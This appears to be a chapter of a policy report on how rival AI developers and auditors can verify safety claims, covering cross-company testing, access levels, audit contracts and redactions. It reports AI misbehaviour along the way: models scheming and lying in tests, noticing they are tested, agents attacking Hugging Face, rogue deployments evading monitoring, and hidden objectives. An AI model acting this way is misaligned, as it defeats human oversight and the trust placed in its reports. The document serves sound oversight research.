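OpenAI designed the scheming scenarios with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. OpenAI also counted the scenarios in which a model never schemed. By the formula in the previous section, if a model doesn't scheme in 100 runs of a scenario, the upper limit on its scheming rate in that scenario is still about 3%.

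These results are harder to interpret because Opus 4 and o3 sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the situation was probably a test. OpenAI could see this in Claude because it had access to Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic ran its tests without access to the reasoning of OpenAI's models. Even with the reasoning visible, OpenAI found deception harder to spot in Opus 4 than in o3, which usually wrote outright that it planned to lie.

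### Faults in the tests

In their reports, neither company disputed the other's findings, and each was more critical of its own tests. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic had found generally matched its own research priorities, and that its newer model, GPT-5, had improved on misuse and flattery.

Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and the software made models request tools by writing special tags in ordinary text instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts, often writing that they would use a tool and then stopping. In the most complex scenarios, on deception and self-preservation, Anthropic's auditor often failed to stage the situation properly and its scorer lost track of events. Anthropic published no figures for these failures.

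OpenAI's automatic grader for jailbreaks tended to count tactful refusals as failures. In one case, a landlord who wanted to turn away families and disabled people asked what to tell applicants. Claude Opus 4 listed lawful criteria such as credit and rental history, and the grader marked this as a successful jailbreak. Such errors affected all the models but were more common for Claude. After reading many transcripts, OpenAI concluded that the errors explained most of the gap between Claude and its own reasoning models on that test.

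Both faults made the other company's models look worse. This could happen without either company intending it, because developers tune their software and graders on the models they use every day. But the bias can also favor the other company's models. OpenAI's specialists found many of their conflict prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, and the company then ran the same prompts on Claude. A prompt that exploits a weakness in one model may not work on another, so Claude's good score on these prompts is weaker evidence than it looks.

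A prover can guard against the first kind of bias by inspecting the test software before any result counts and by having people re-grade a random sample of answers. The verifier can guard against the second by spending time developing attacks specific to the rival's model. OpenAI found the exercise fairly straightforward to run, though it wanted more standardised software. Anthropic stressed the logistical effort and the need for expertise in unfamiliar models, and expected such exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing.

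### What direct testing can establish

Direct testing shows how a model behaves on tests its developer did not choose. A developer that writes its own tests can overlook a whole category of behaviour or quietly drop a test with embarrassing results. OpenAI noted that Anthropic had tested some areas outside OpenAI's usual priorities, including whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. A rival is also credible when it reports something against its own interest. Anthropic's finding that o3 matched or beat Anthropic's own models is more convincing than the same statement from OpenAI would be.

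The exercise was still exploratory and did not verify a safety claim in the sense used here. The companies set no thresholds in their reports, and both warned against exact comparisons.

Testing can't verify some claims, however well the companies prepare. A model's answers don't show what data its developer trained it on, how employees use it internally, or whether they have a version with fewer restrictions. Both companies also tested only models already on sale. By the time they published, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1, so the results partly described models that were no longer the newest.

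Testing a rival's released models leaves out the ones it is still evaluating internally. In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations. A rival could have tested every model OpenAI sold that month without testing that one.

The prover can relax its filters for the verifier only if it knows which account the verifier is using. It could then send that account's requests to a more cautious version of the model, and the verifier might not be able to detect this from the answers alone.

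### Levels of access

How much a tester can learn about a model depends on how much of it the tester can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the levels of access below.

| Level | What the tester gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Observing how the model answers chosen requests |
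| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Spotting near misses, where the model almost gave a forbidden answer |
| White-box | Weights and internal computations | Stronger attacks, inspection of the model's workings, and retraining |
| Outside-the-box | Training methods, data, code and the developer's own test results | Judging how the developer built the model, and aiming tests at likely weak points |

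Outside-the-box access gives information about the developer's work and can be combined with black-, grey- or white-box access. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had black-box access to each other's models, with some filters relaxed. OpenAI could also see Claude's reasoning, which brought its access closer to grey-box.

### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because a failed search is weak evidence of safety. The number of possible requests is practically unlimited, and a black-box tester has to find the dangerous ones by trial and error. With the weights, a tester can calculate how small changes to a request would shift the answer, and use those calculations to search for a request that defeats the safeguards. If this more powerful search also finds nothing, that is better evidence that the model is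 safe.

White-box testers can also examine the model's internal activity for knowledge or habits that its answers don't reveal. They can also train the model a little further, as a thief with the weights might, to see whether its refusals were hiding a dangerous ability. The developer doesn't have to hand over a copy for any of this, because it could run the tester's methods on its own machines or let the tester work on its premises. The paper more modestly concludes that auditors should always state what access they had, since a clean result means little without that information.

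*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, arguing that outputs are evidence about the actual system, whereas a document may be inaccurate. With black-box access, a tester can also repeat queries easily and use the same method whatever the model's internal design, and the developer faces fewer risks than with deeper access. Black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient, so the two positions are compatible. They differ over what a tester should accept when the developer offers only an API.

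A later experiment supports the case for deeper access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model through an API, failed. The API-only result rests on one team, and the experiment can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. But the task closely resembled the one a verifier faces when it suspects that a prover has missed or hidden something.

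The EU's AI Code of Practice also directs signatories to give independent external evaluators adequate access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Examples include access to a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safety measures. Signatories may go without external evaluators if they can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they cannot find any evaluators despite reasonable efforts.

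However, the code describes access for independent evaluators, and giving the same access to a rival is much riskier. Full white-box access would give a competitor the weights, which a developer has the strongest reasons to protect. Even grey-box access can reveal proprietary details. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used word probabilities from OpenAI's public API to reconstruct one layer from each of two older OpenAI models for under $20. Direct tests between rivals will therefore probably stay close to black-box, with deeper access reserved for auditors under confidentiality agreements or for tests run on secure hardware.

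### What each company risks

Testing a prover's model can expose the verifier's questions, because every request passes through the prover's computers in readable form. The prover can record the questions and train on them. To limit this risk, the verifier can hold back some questions for later or use automated auditors that generate new conversations each time. Anthropic instead released several of its tools publicly so that other developers could use them without a joint project. This helps the industry find problems, but a prover can prepare for a public test.

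The prover risks having its model's outputs used for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to give it some of the same abilities at lower cost. A test doesn't need to be very large to produce useful training data. If Anthropic's conversation totals are for each model, its automated auditor collected about 26,000 replies per model (16 from each of 1,000 conversations and 40 from each of 250 longer ones). Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford trained Alpaca, a small model that followed instructions well, on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model.

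The comparison exaggerates the danger in the 2025 exercise. Replies to strange scenarios about bombs and delusions would make poor general training data, and Anthropic could already buy ordinary answers from OpenAI's API, within its terms of service. The risk is greater with an unreleased model, whose answers a rival cannot buy, and with written reasoning, which shows how the model reaches an answer.

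Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* noted that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools in the same month the reports appeared, after OpenAI's programmers allegedly broke its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. A testing agreement can reduce this risk by limiting the number of requests, confining them to one account and keeping the results away from staff who train models. It can also require the verifier to delete the answers, but then the verifier cannot defend its findings if the prover disputes them. A trusted third party could keep the only copy of the transcripts.

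A test also gives the rival a list of the model's weaknesses and creates a legal problem for the model's developer. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, points out that if the developer releases the model despite a competitor's documented warning, the warning becomes a record of known risk. Someone harmed later could use it in court. This makes a warning harder to ignore, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to advise against the test.

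### No published repeat in 2026

No developer appears to have published a second exercise of this kind in 2026, though OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated one. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks on 21 September. Lawyers for both companies worked early in the year to complete a legally binding agreement, according to a summary by the Korean broadcaster SBS, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and kept none of the other's data. The draft excluded unreleased models, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

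Accounts of what happened next conflict. SBS cited a source who said it was unclear whether the companies had finalized the deal before the July attack, and both companies declined to comment. Ehsan reported second-hand that they had abandoned it for unknown reasons. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the talks as still under way.

Elon Musk proposed a broader arrangement that September. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reported that he wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies to let competitors test their models before release. He conceded that rivals might not catch everything but thought they would be far more likely to find problems than a developer checking its own work. His plan would cover unreleased models, which the OpenAI–Anthropic draft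 left out, so it would expose more of what each company wants to keep secret. Musk said his competitors had not agreed.

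## Running an audit under a confidentiality agreement

An outside auditor can examine much of what rivals miss when they test each other's products, including unreleased models, training records and the way a company's own staff use AI. The developer making a claim shows its confidential evidence to a trusted third party, which reports a conclusion to people who may not see that evidence. Apollo Research argues that such a review lends credibility to a developer's claims without disclosing sensitive information. An outside organisation can also develop expertise in a narrow subject, such as how models come to scheme against their makers, and use it at several companies.

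The auditor and the prover sign a contract that sets what the auditor may see and publish, and what the prover may remove. A rival that reads the audit report depends on this contract without being a party to it. If the report contains few bad findings, the prover may be careful, or the contract may have kept the bad findings out. The rival therefore needs to know the contract's terms as well as the auditor's conclusions.

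An audit usually has five steps. The parties agree on the scope, the developer provides access, the auditor writes up its findings in private, the developer reviews them for confidential material, and the auditor publishes a report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, followed these steps with the rival developers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, and published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on 19 May. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and let it use their models for free, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

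### Agreeing on the scope

METR studied the AI agents that the four developers were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. It asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission) and whether it could survive the company's security and monitoring. METR sorted the evidence by means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed).

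METR's exercise covered companies rather than particular models, so it included systems that were not for sale. METR designed it to repeat at intervals instead of waiting for product launches. Earlier outside testing was narrower. OpenAI describes asking outside teams to test one capability at a time with their own methods, often on an early, pre-release version of a model.

However, METR was answering its own question, not checking a developer's claim. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) defends this approach. Cotra, who worked on METR's later review of the Hugging Face attack, argues that what companies say about losing control of AI is too vague to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should first produce much more evidence about the risk. An open investigation can find problems that nobody had thought to ask about, but a rival may not learn from the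 report whether a competitor monitors every training run.

### Providing access

All four companies let METR use their most capable internal models at the time and read the models' unedited written reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and how fast their AI was improving. METR combined this with its own tests, tests of public models and published documents.

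METR had more evidence about Anthropic than about the other companies because it also used findings from a tester who had worked inside Anthropic and tried to defeat its internal monitoring. An Anthropic employee had arranged this work separately. METR said it hoped to do similar work with other companies.

Some of what an auditor receives is only the developer's own account. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided two versions of the model and its reasoning, along with answers to a questionnaire about key claims. Such answers are unverified until the auditor compares them with logs, code or another person's account.

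The developer also controls the physical conditions of an audit. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test deeper access to its code, internal documents and some technical staff. OpenAI had the visitors escorted on site and gave them devices that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The article notes that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. Escorts and company devices reduce that risk, but they may also let the developer see which files the auditors open and whom they talk to.

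### Private findings and the developer's review

After the assessment, METR wrote a separate private report for each of the four companies. Each company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A private stage lets the developer correct errors before they spread and gives it time to react to bad news.

In this pilot, a company could withdraw without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved any non-public information for publication. Readers know that the four named companies stayed, but they can't tell whether a fifth joined and left after reading its private report.

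The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a decision it called a "subjective judgment call". Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. They had no right to approve it, though METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

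METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements that had required company approval. For its next report on OpenAI, the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, however, METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

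The July pilot's terms were stricter in another respect. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Unlike readers of the June post, who at least knew that OpenAI had approved it, readers of the summary could not know whether anything was missing.

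### What a rival could learn from the May report

METR concluded that agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. This conclusion is about the companies as a group, and it could hold even if one of them were much less careful than the other three. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, so an engineer at Google could not learn from the report whether Meta was more careful than OpenAI.

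METR acknowledged that it wrote cautiously because its work depends on good relations with developers. This affected how readily it contested redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its main assessment.

The participants may have learned slightly more than other readers. If a report attributes an incident to one of four participating companies without naming it, a participant that knows it was not responsible can narrow the candidates to three. If only two companies took part, anonymity would not protect either from the other.

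The May report showed that four competitors can submit to the same assessor and procedure, but it gave each very little assurance about any one of the others. A company that wants such assurance about a rival needs a report on that rival alone and on stated claims.

### The agreements OpenAI announced in November

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, who are evaluators that work inside a developer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September in which it and other developers promised independent assessments.

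| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment evaluations leave out, and how to improve them |
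| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to help with monitoring and debugging |

These assessments differ in how useful they are to an outsider. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, and it has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring as well. Goodfire will publish some findings, but it works primarily for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work. Even if the research is good, a rival would have little reason to treat a debugging project as an audit.

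Apollo's agreement comes closest to checking safety claims in the sense used here. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims about "subversion", meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions:

- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it;
- models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally;
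- if a model reasoned about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims. Each will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions that Apollo could not assess.

To support the claim about internal use, Apollo would need a complete record of how OpenAI's staff used the models. Even then, finding no attempt in the record would be reassuring only if an attempt would have been visible there. If Apollo finds that models can hide their reasoning, a clean record will mean much less, so a rival should read the two findings together.

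For the training claim, Apollo will be able to examine code, datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the models' available reasoning and the rewards they received. It can also query model versions saved during training. But the access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

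### Redactions and company statements

The same principle applies to Apollo's reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because it dislikes a finding. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. These terms protect Apollo's conclusions better than the evidence for them. If the facts that would convince a sceptical reader are confidential, OpenAI could have them removed while leaving a critical conclusion in place.

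A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish this information only if it establishes it independently or OpenAI confirms it in a company statement, which is a formal written confirmation of a fact that an assessor could not establish alone. If OpenAI declines to make the statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells the assessors that monitoring was off for a weekend in October. If the assessors find a matching gap in the logs, they can report it on their own authority. If the logs are unclear, they can ask OpenAI to confirm or deny the gap. A denial puts the company on record. If OpenAI refuses to answer, the assessors can write only that they asked for a statement about monitoring coverage and did not get one.

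Such a rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken, know only part of the story, or accidentally mention a trade secret. The company also can't later dismiss its own statement as one person's misunderstanding, as it could with an employee's remark. But the people best placed to contradict the company's account can get their evidence published only if the company confirms it or other evidence supports it. Asking the company for a statement might also reveal who talked, particularly if few people knew the fact.

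A rival should treat a refused statement as missing evidence, not as proof of wrongdoing, because a company could refuse for legal or commercial reasons. But if the company refuses several statements on the same subject, the rival has reason to give the related claim little weight.

### The pledge of employee-like access

Sam Altman had promised more in September. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, he pledged that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the November agreements fell far short.

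Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She said interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

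Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and one of three safety employees the company later fired. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have real employee-level access and are not hired for a specific job. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly walk back.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered the most important tools and models for assessing the key claims.

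The restrictions matter more for some claims than for others. Apollo can test whether a model attempts subversion without reading anyone's messages, because it can run the model itself. Messages that staff wrote at the time would greatly help it find out what happened during months of internal use. Staff wrote them for one another rather than to persuade an auditor, and they may mention incidents that never reached a formal report. A narrow scope also prevents Apollo from following a lead into another model or an earlier period. The agreements are better suited to checking the claims OpenAI chose than to discovering what those claims leave out.

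Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's September commitment. His conclusion is hard to dispute on the published terms, since an ordinary employee does not need permission to talk to colleagues.

### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic announced its own programme on 15 October. The company reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team's six members received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

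Customer data, legally privileged communications, and details of model architecture are exceptions. According to Infobae, employees may not share them with METR, but according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic can have them removed from METR's publications. The difference matters because METR could base its conclusions partly on architecture details that it had seen but could not publish.

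Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories that the parties defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the contents. Only METR holds the highest of Anthropic's three levels for evaluators, and the others have weaker terms. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information than those at the lowest and can publish without permission. Those at the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture, whose commercial ties raise separate questions about independence. A rival that reads about "independent evaluation" at Anthropic has to find out which level the evaluator holds.

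These terms are more generous than OpenAI's on both conversations and publication, but the problem of scale remains. Anthropic compared its plan to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out that large banks get teams of examiners, and that six people reading everything an AI developer produces would spend most of their time keeping up. His objection also applies to Apollo's six people. If they all work full time for four months, they will have 24 person-months for four difficult claims.

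### When the redactions are aimed at competitors

On 5 November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work had begun earlier and was separate from the embedded programme, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews.

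Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study, a much wider right than it has under the October terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

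Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This makes verification between rivals difficult, because the developers that most need the evidence to believe the conclusion are the ones Anthropic wanted to keep it from.

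The public text still gave competitors useful information. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists much of it. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been growing at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers also learned that Anthropic had three unreleased models and had finished training one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. A competitor could use these dates to estimate how often Anthropic completes a major training run.

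Cotra argues for publishing as much evidence as possible, partly because companies learn about each other's safety work mainly through public documents. She and McCandlish may be thinking of different material. A detailed account of how a developer monitors its agents would help rivals protect their own, but explaining why its models are improving so quickly would help them speed up their own AI development. Auditors could often publish more about monitoring without revealing the reasons for that improvement, as long as they left out the details of detectors.

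An auditor that sees both the confidential and public versions of a developer's document can check whether the public one gives a fair impression. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic shared both versions of that report with METR. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence the report relied on. METR (2026) was still able to publish an unfavourable verdict, concluding in May that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

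For Anthropic's August report, METR again had the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed on the speed-up in Anthropic's research. The public version put it at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it was more likely to be lower. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but hid how close that estimate was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

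### Reading a large record in a short time

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, METR published what it called a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. METR's *Featured Research* dates the investigation to 26 August and lists it as a partnership, METR's label for work done with a developer's involvement. Cotra writes that METR described its methods in an appendix but did not share its prompts or code. The existence of prompts suggests that AI models helped to analyse the material, which is almost unavoidable when a few people investigate the activity of many agents.

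Suppose two auditors have five days on site and 50,000 messages between agents to read. At one message a minute each, eight hours a day, they can read 4,800 between them, just under 10%. An AI reader can go through all 50,000 and flag, say, 2,000 for the auditors to read themselves. This makes a short visit far more productive, especially for reconstructing what the agents did, in what order, and what reasons they wrote down.

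The auditors also need to know what the AI reader missed. If they draw 300 of the 48,000 unflagged messages at random and find nothing relevant, the formula for zero failures gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share of relevant messages, or about 480 messages. One of those could explain the incident, so a claim that "no agent discussed this" needs a much larger sample or a different kind of search.

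The results also depend on the instructions given to the AI reader. If asked to find plans to steal passwords, it may miss an agent that persuades a colleague to ignore a warning. Without the prompts, a rival can't judge what the search would have missed or repeat it on its own records. Cotra still thinks METR published enough evidence for a careful reader to interpret the incident about as well as she can.

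It also matters whose model the auditor uses to read the material. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the November study and that METR used them mostly for data analysis. If an audit is meant to determine whether a developer's models can be trusted, the auditor should repeat part of the analysis with another company's model.

Even with more time or better AI readers, auditors can't reconstruct actions that nobody logged, and an investigation of one incident doesn't show how many similar ones went unnoticed. Messages between agents also contain little about managers' decisions, such as why they approved an evaluation or ignored a warning. To answer those questions, auditors need interviews and internal correspondence, the kind of access that critics found missing from OpenAI's November agreements.

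### Clauses to look for

The terms of publication have varied widely, even for the same auditor and the same developer.

| Audit | What the developer could control | Whether the auditor could disclose redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company report, May | Which non-public facts appeared | Yes, where METR judged them highly relevant |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Approval of the whole post | Not specified |
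| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Redaction of sensitive information from a broad summary | No |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research, published in November | Redaction of any non-public information | Yes, and whether findings depended on them |
| METR embedded at Anthropic, from October | Redaction within narrow, predefined categories | Yes, and whether they were justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Redaction of confidential information, but not of findings for being unfavourable | Yes, and how they affect the conclusions |

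Before relying on a report, a rival should ask to see the agreement behind it, or at least the clauses on access and publication. If it can influence the drafting, it could propose wording such as this for the most important ones:

The auditor decides when to publish and does not need the developer's approval. The developer has ten working days to request redactions, and may request them only for customer data, legally privileged material, security vulnerabilities it has not yet fixed, and listed technical secrets. The auditor marks each redaction in the report, gives its category, and states whether any conclusion depends on the redacted material. If either party ends the audit early, the auditor publishes the date and the claims it had not finished assessing.

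The ten-day limit stops a developer from delaying a report until it is out of date. The last sentence prevents anyone from quietly withdrawing from the audit. The list of technical secrets needs careful wording, because a category such as "information about training" would cover almost everything a rival wants to know.

Several other clauses affect how much the conclusions are worth:

- The scope should include the claim that the rival cares about, in the wording it expects.
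- The auditor should be able to list the requests for access that the developer refused, with the reason for each. Security and intellectual property are legitimate reasons, but they could also cover most of the important evidence.
- Auditors should choose whom to interview and be able to speak to them without a manager present. Employees should be able to approach the auditors without first telling the company, and the company should promise not to punish them for it.
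- The report should separate facts that the auditor established from facts that rest on a company statement, and it should list the statements that the developer declined to make.
- If the developer fixes a problem during the audit, the report should state whether the auditor tested the fix. METR and Redwood, for example, made clear that they had not verified the fixes OpenAI reported after their pilot.
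- The developer should preserve the evidence, sealed and on its own premises, for an agreed period. If a rival disputes the conclusion, a second auditor can then examine the same material.
- A rival should be able to put a limited number of written questions to the auditor after publication. The auditor could answer "yes", "no" or "I can't say".

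## Choosing an auditor that rivals will believe

Even with good contract terms, a rival that can't see the evidence has to rely on the auditor's judgement. The auditor might miss a problem because it is incompetent, or find one and keep quiet because it depends on the prover, has nothing to lose by being wrong, or has signed away the right to publish.

An auditor's competence is hard to judge in such a young field. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports an estimate that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The estimate comes from Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes laws on independent verification. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI well, and that testing many agents working together adds further sources of error.

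Two rivals could test candidate auditors before choosing one. In the hidden-objectives experiment described earlier, the researchers had planted the fault, so they knew which teams had found it. The companies could likewise plant ten faults in an older model and give each candidate the same access and time that the real audit will allow. If the chosen auditor later reports no problems, that report is much stronger evidence if the auditor found eight of the ten faults than if it found two. A single organisation may not know enough about biology, security and company management to check every claim, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia.

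Liability gives an auditor a reason to make the tedious extra check. But an audit contract usually protects the client, here the prover, which won't complain about a report that is too flattering. The contract could name the rival as entitled to rely on the report and to claim damages, up to a limit, if the auditor was negligent. Without a limit, small non-profits might refuse the work. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on their assessments of a developer. Insurers may struggle to price this risk, since one AI failure could harm people in many countries at once.

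### When the audited company selects and pays

A developer that chooses its own auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient if they want another contract. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. The paper adds that an auditor can also lose its independence by relying on one client, holding the client's shares or hoping for a job there.

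The conflict can distort results even when every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor independently has a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model. A developer that privately consults three auditors about such a model and publishes only the most favourable report has a 49% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.8³). The rival should therefore ask the prover to list every auditor it approached about the claim.

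Auditors who take no fee can still depend on the developer for access and time. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, agreed to five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra before its release and received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of METR and Redwood's review of the Hugging Face attack and provided data on only one week of it.

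### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence on this conflict comes from pollution audits in India. The state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to submit regular environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year randomised trial of a different system. Of the 473 plants in the trial, they put 233 under the new rules and left the others to hire auditors as before. They made four changes:

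- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so no plant paid its own auditor.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' pollution readings.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how accurate their readings were.

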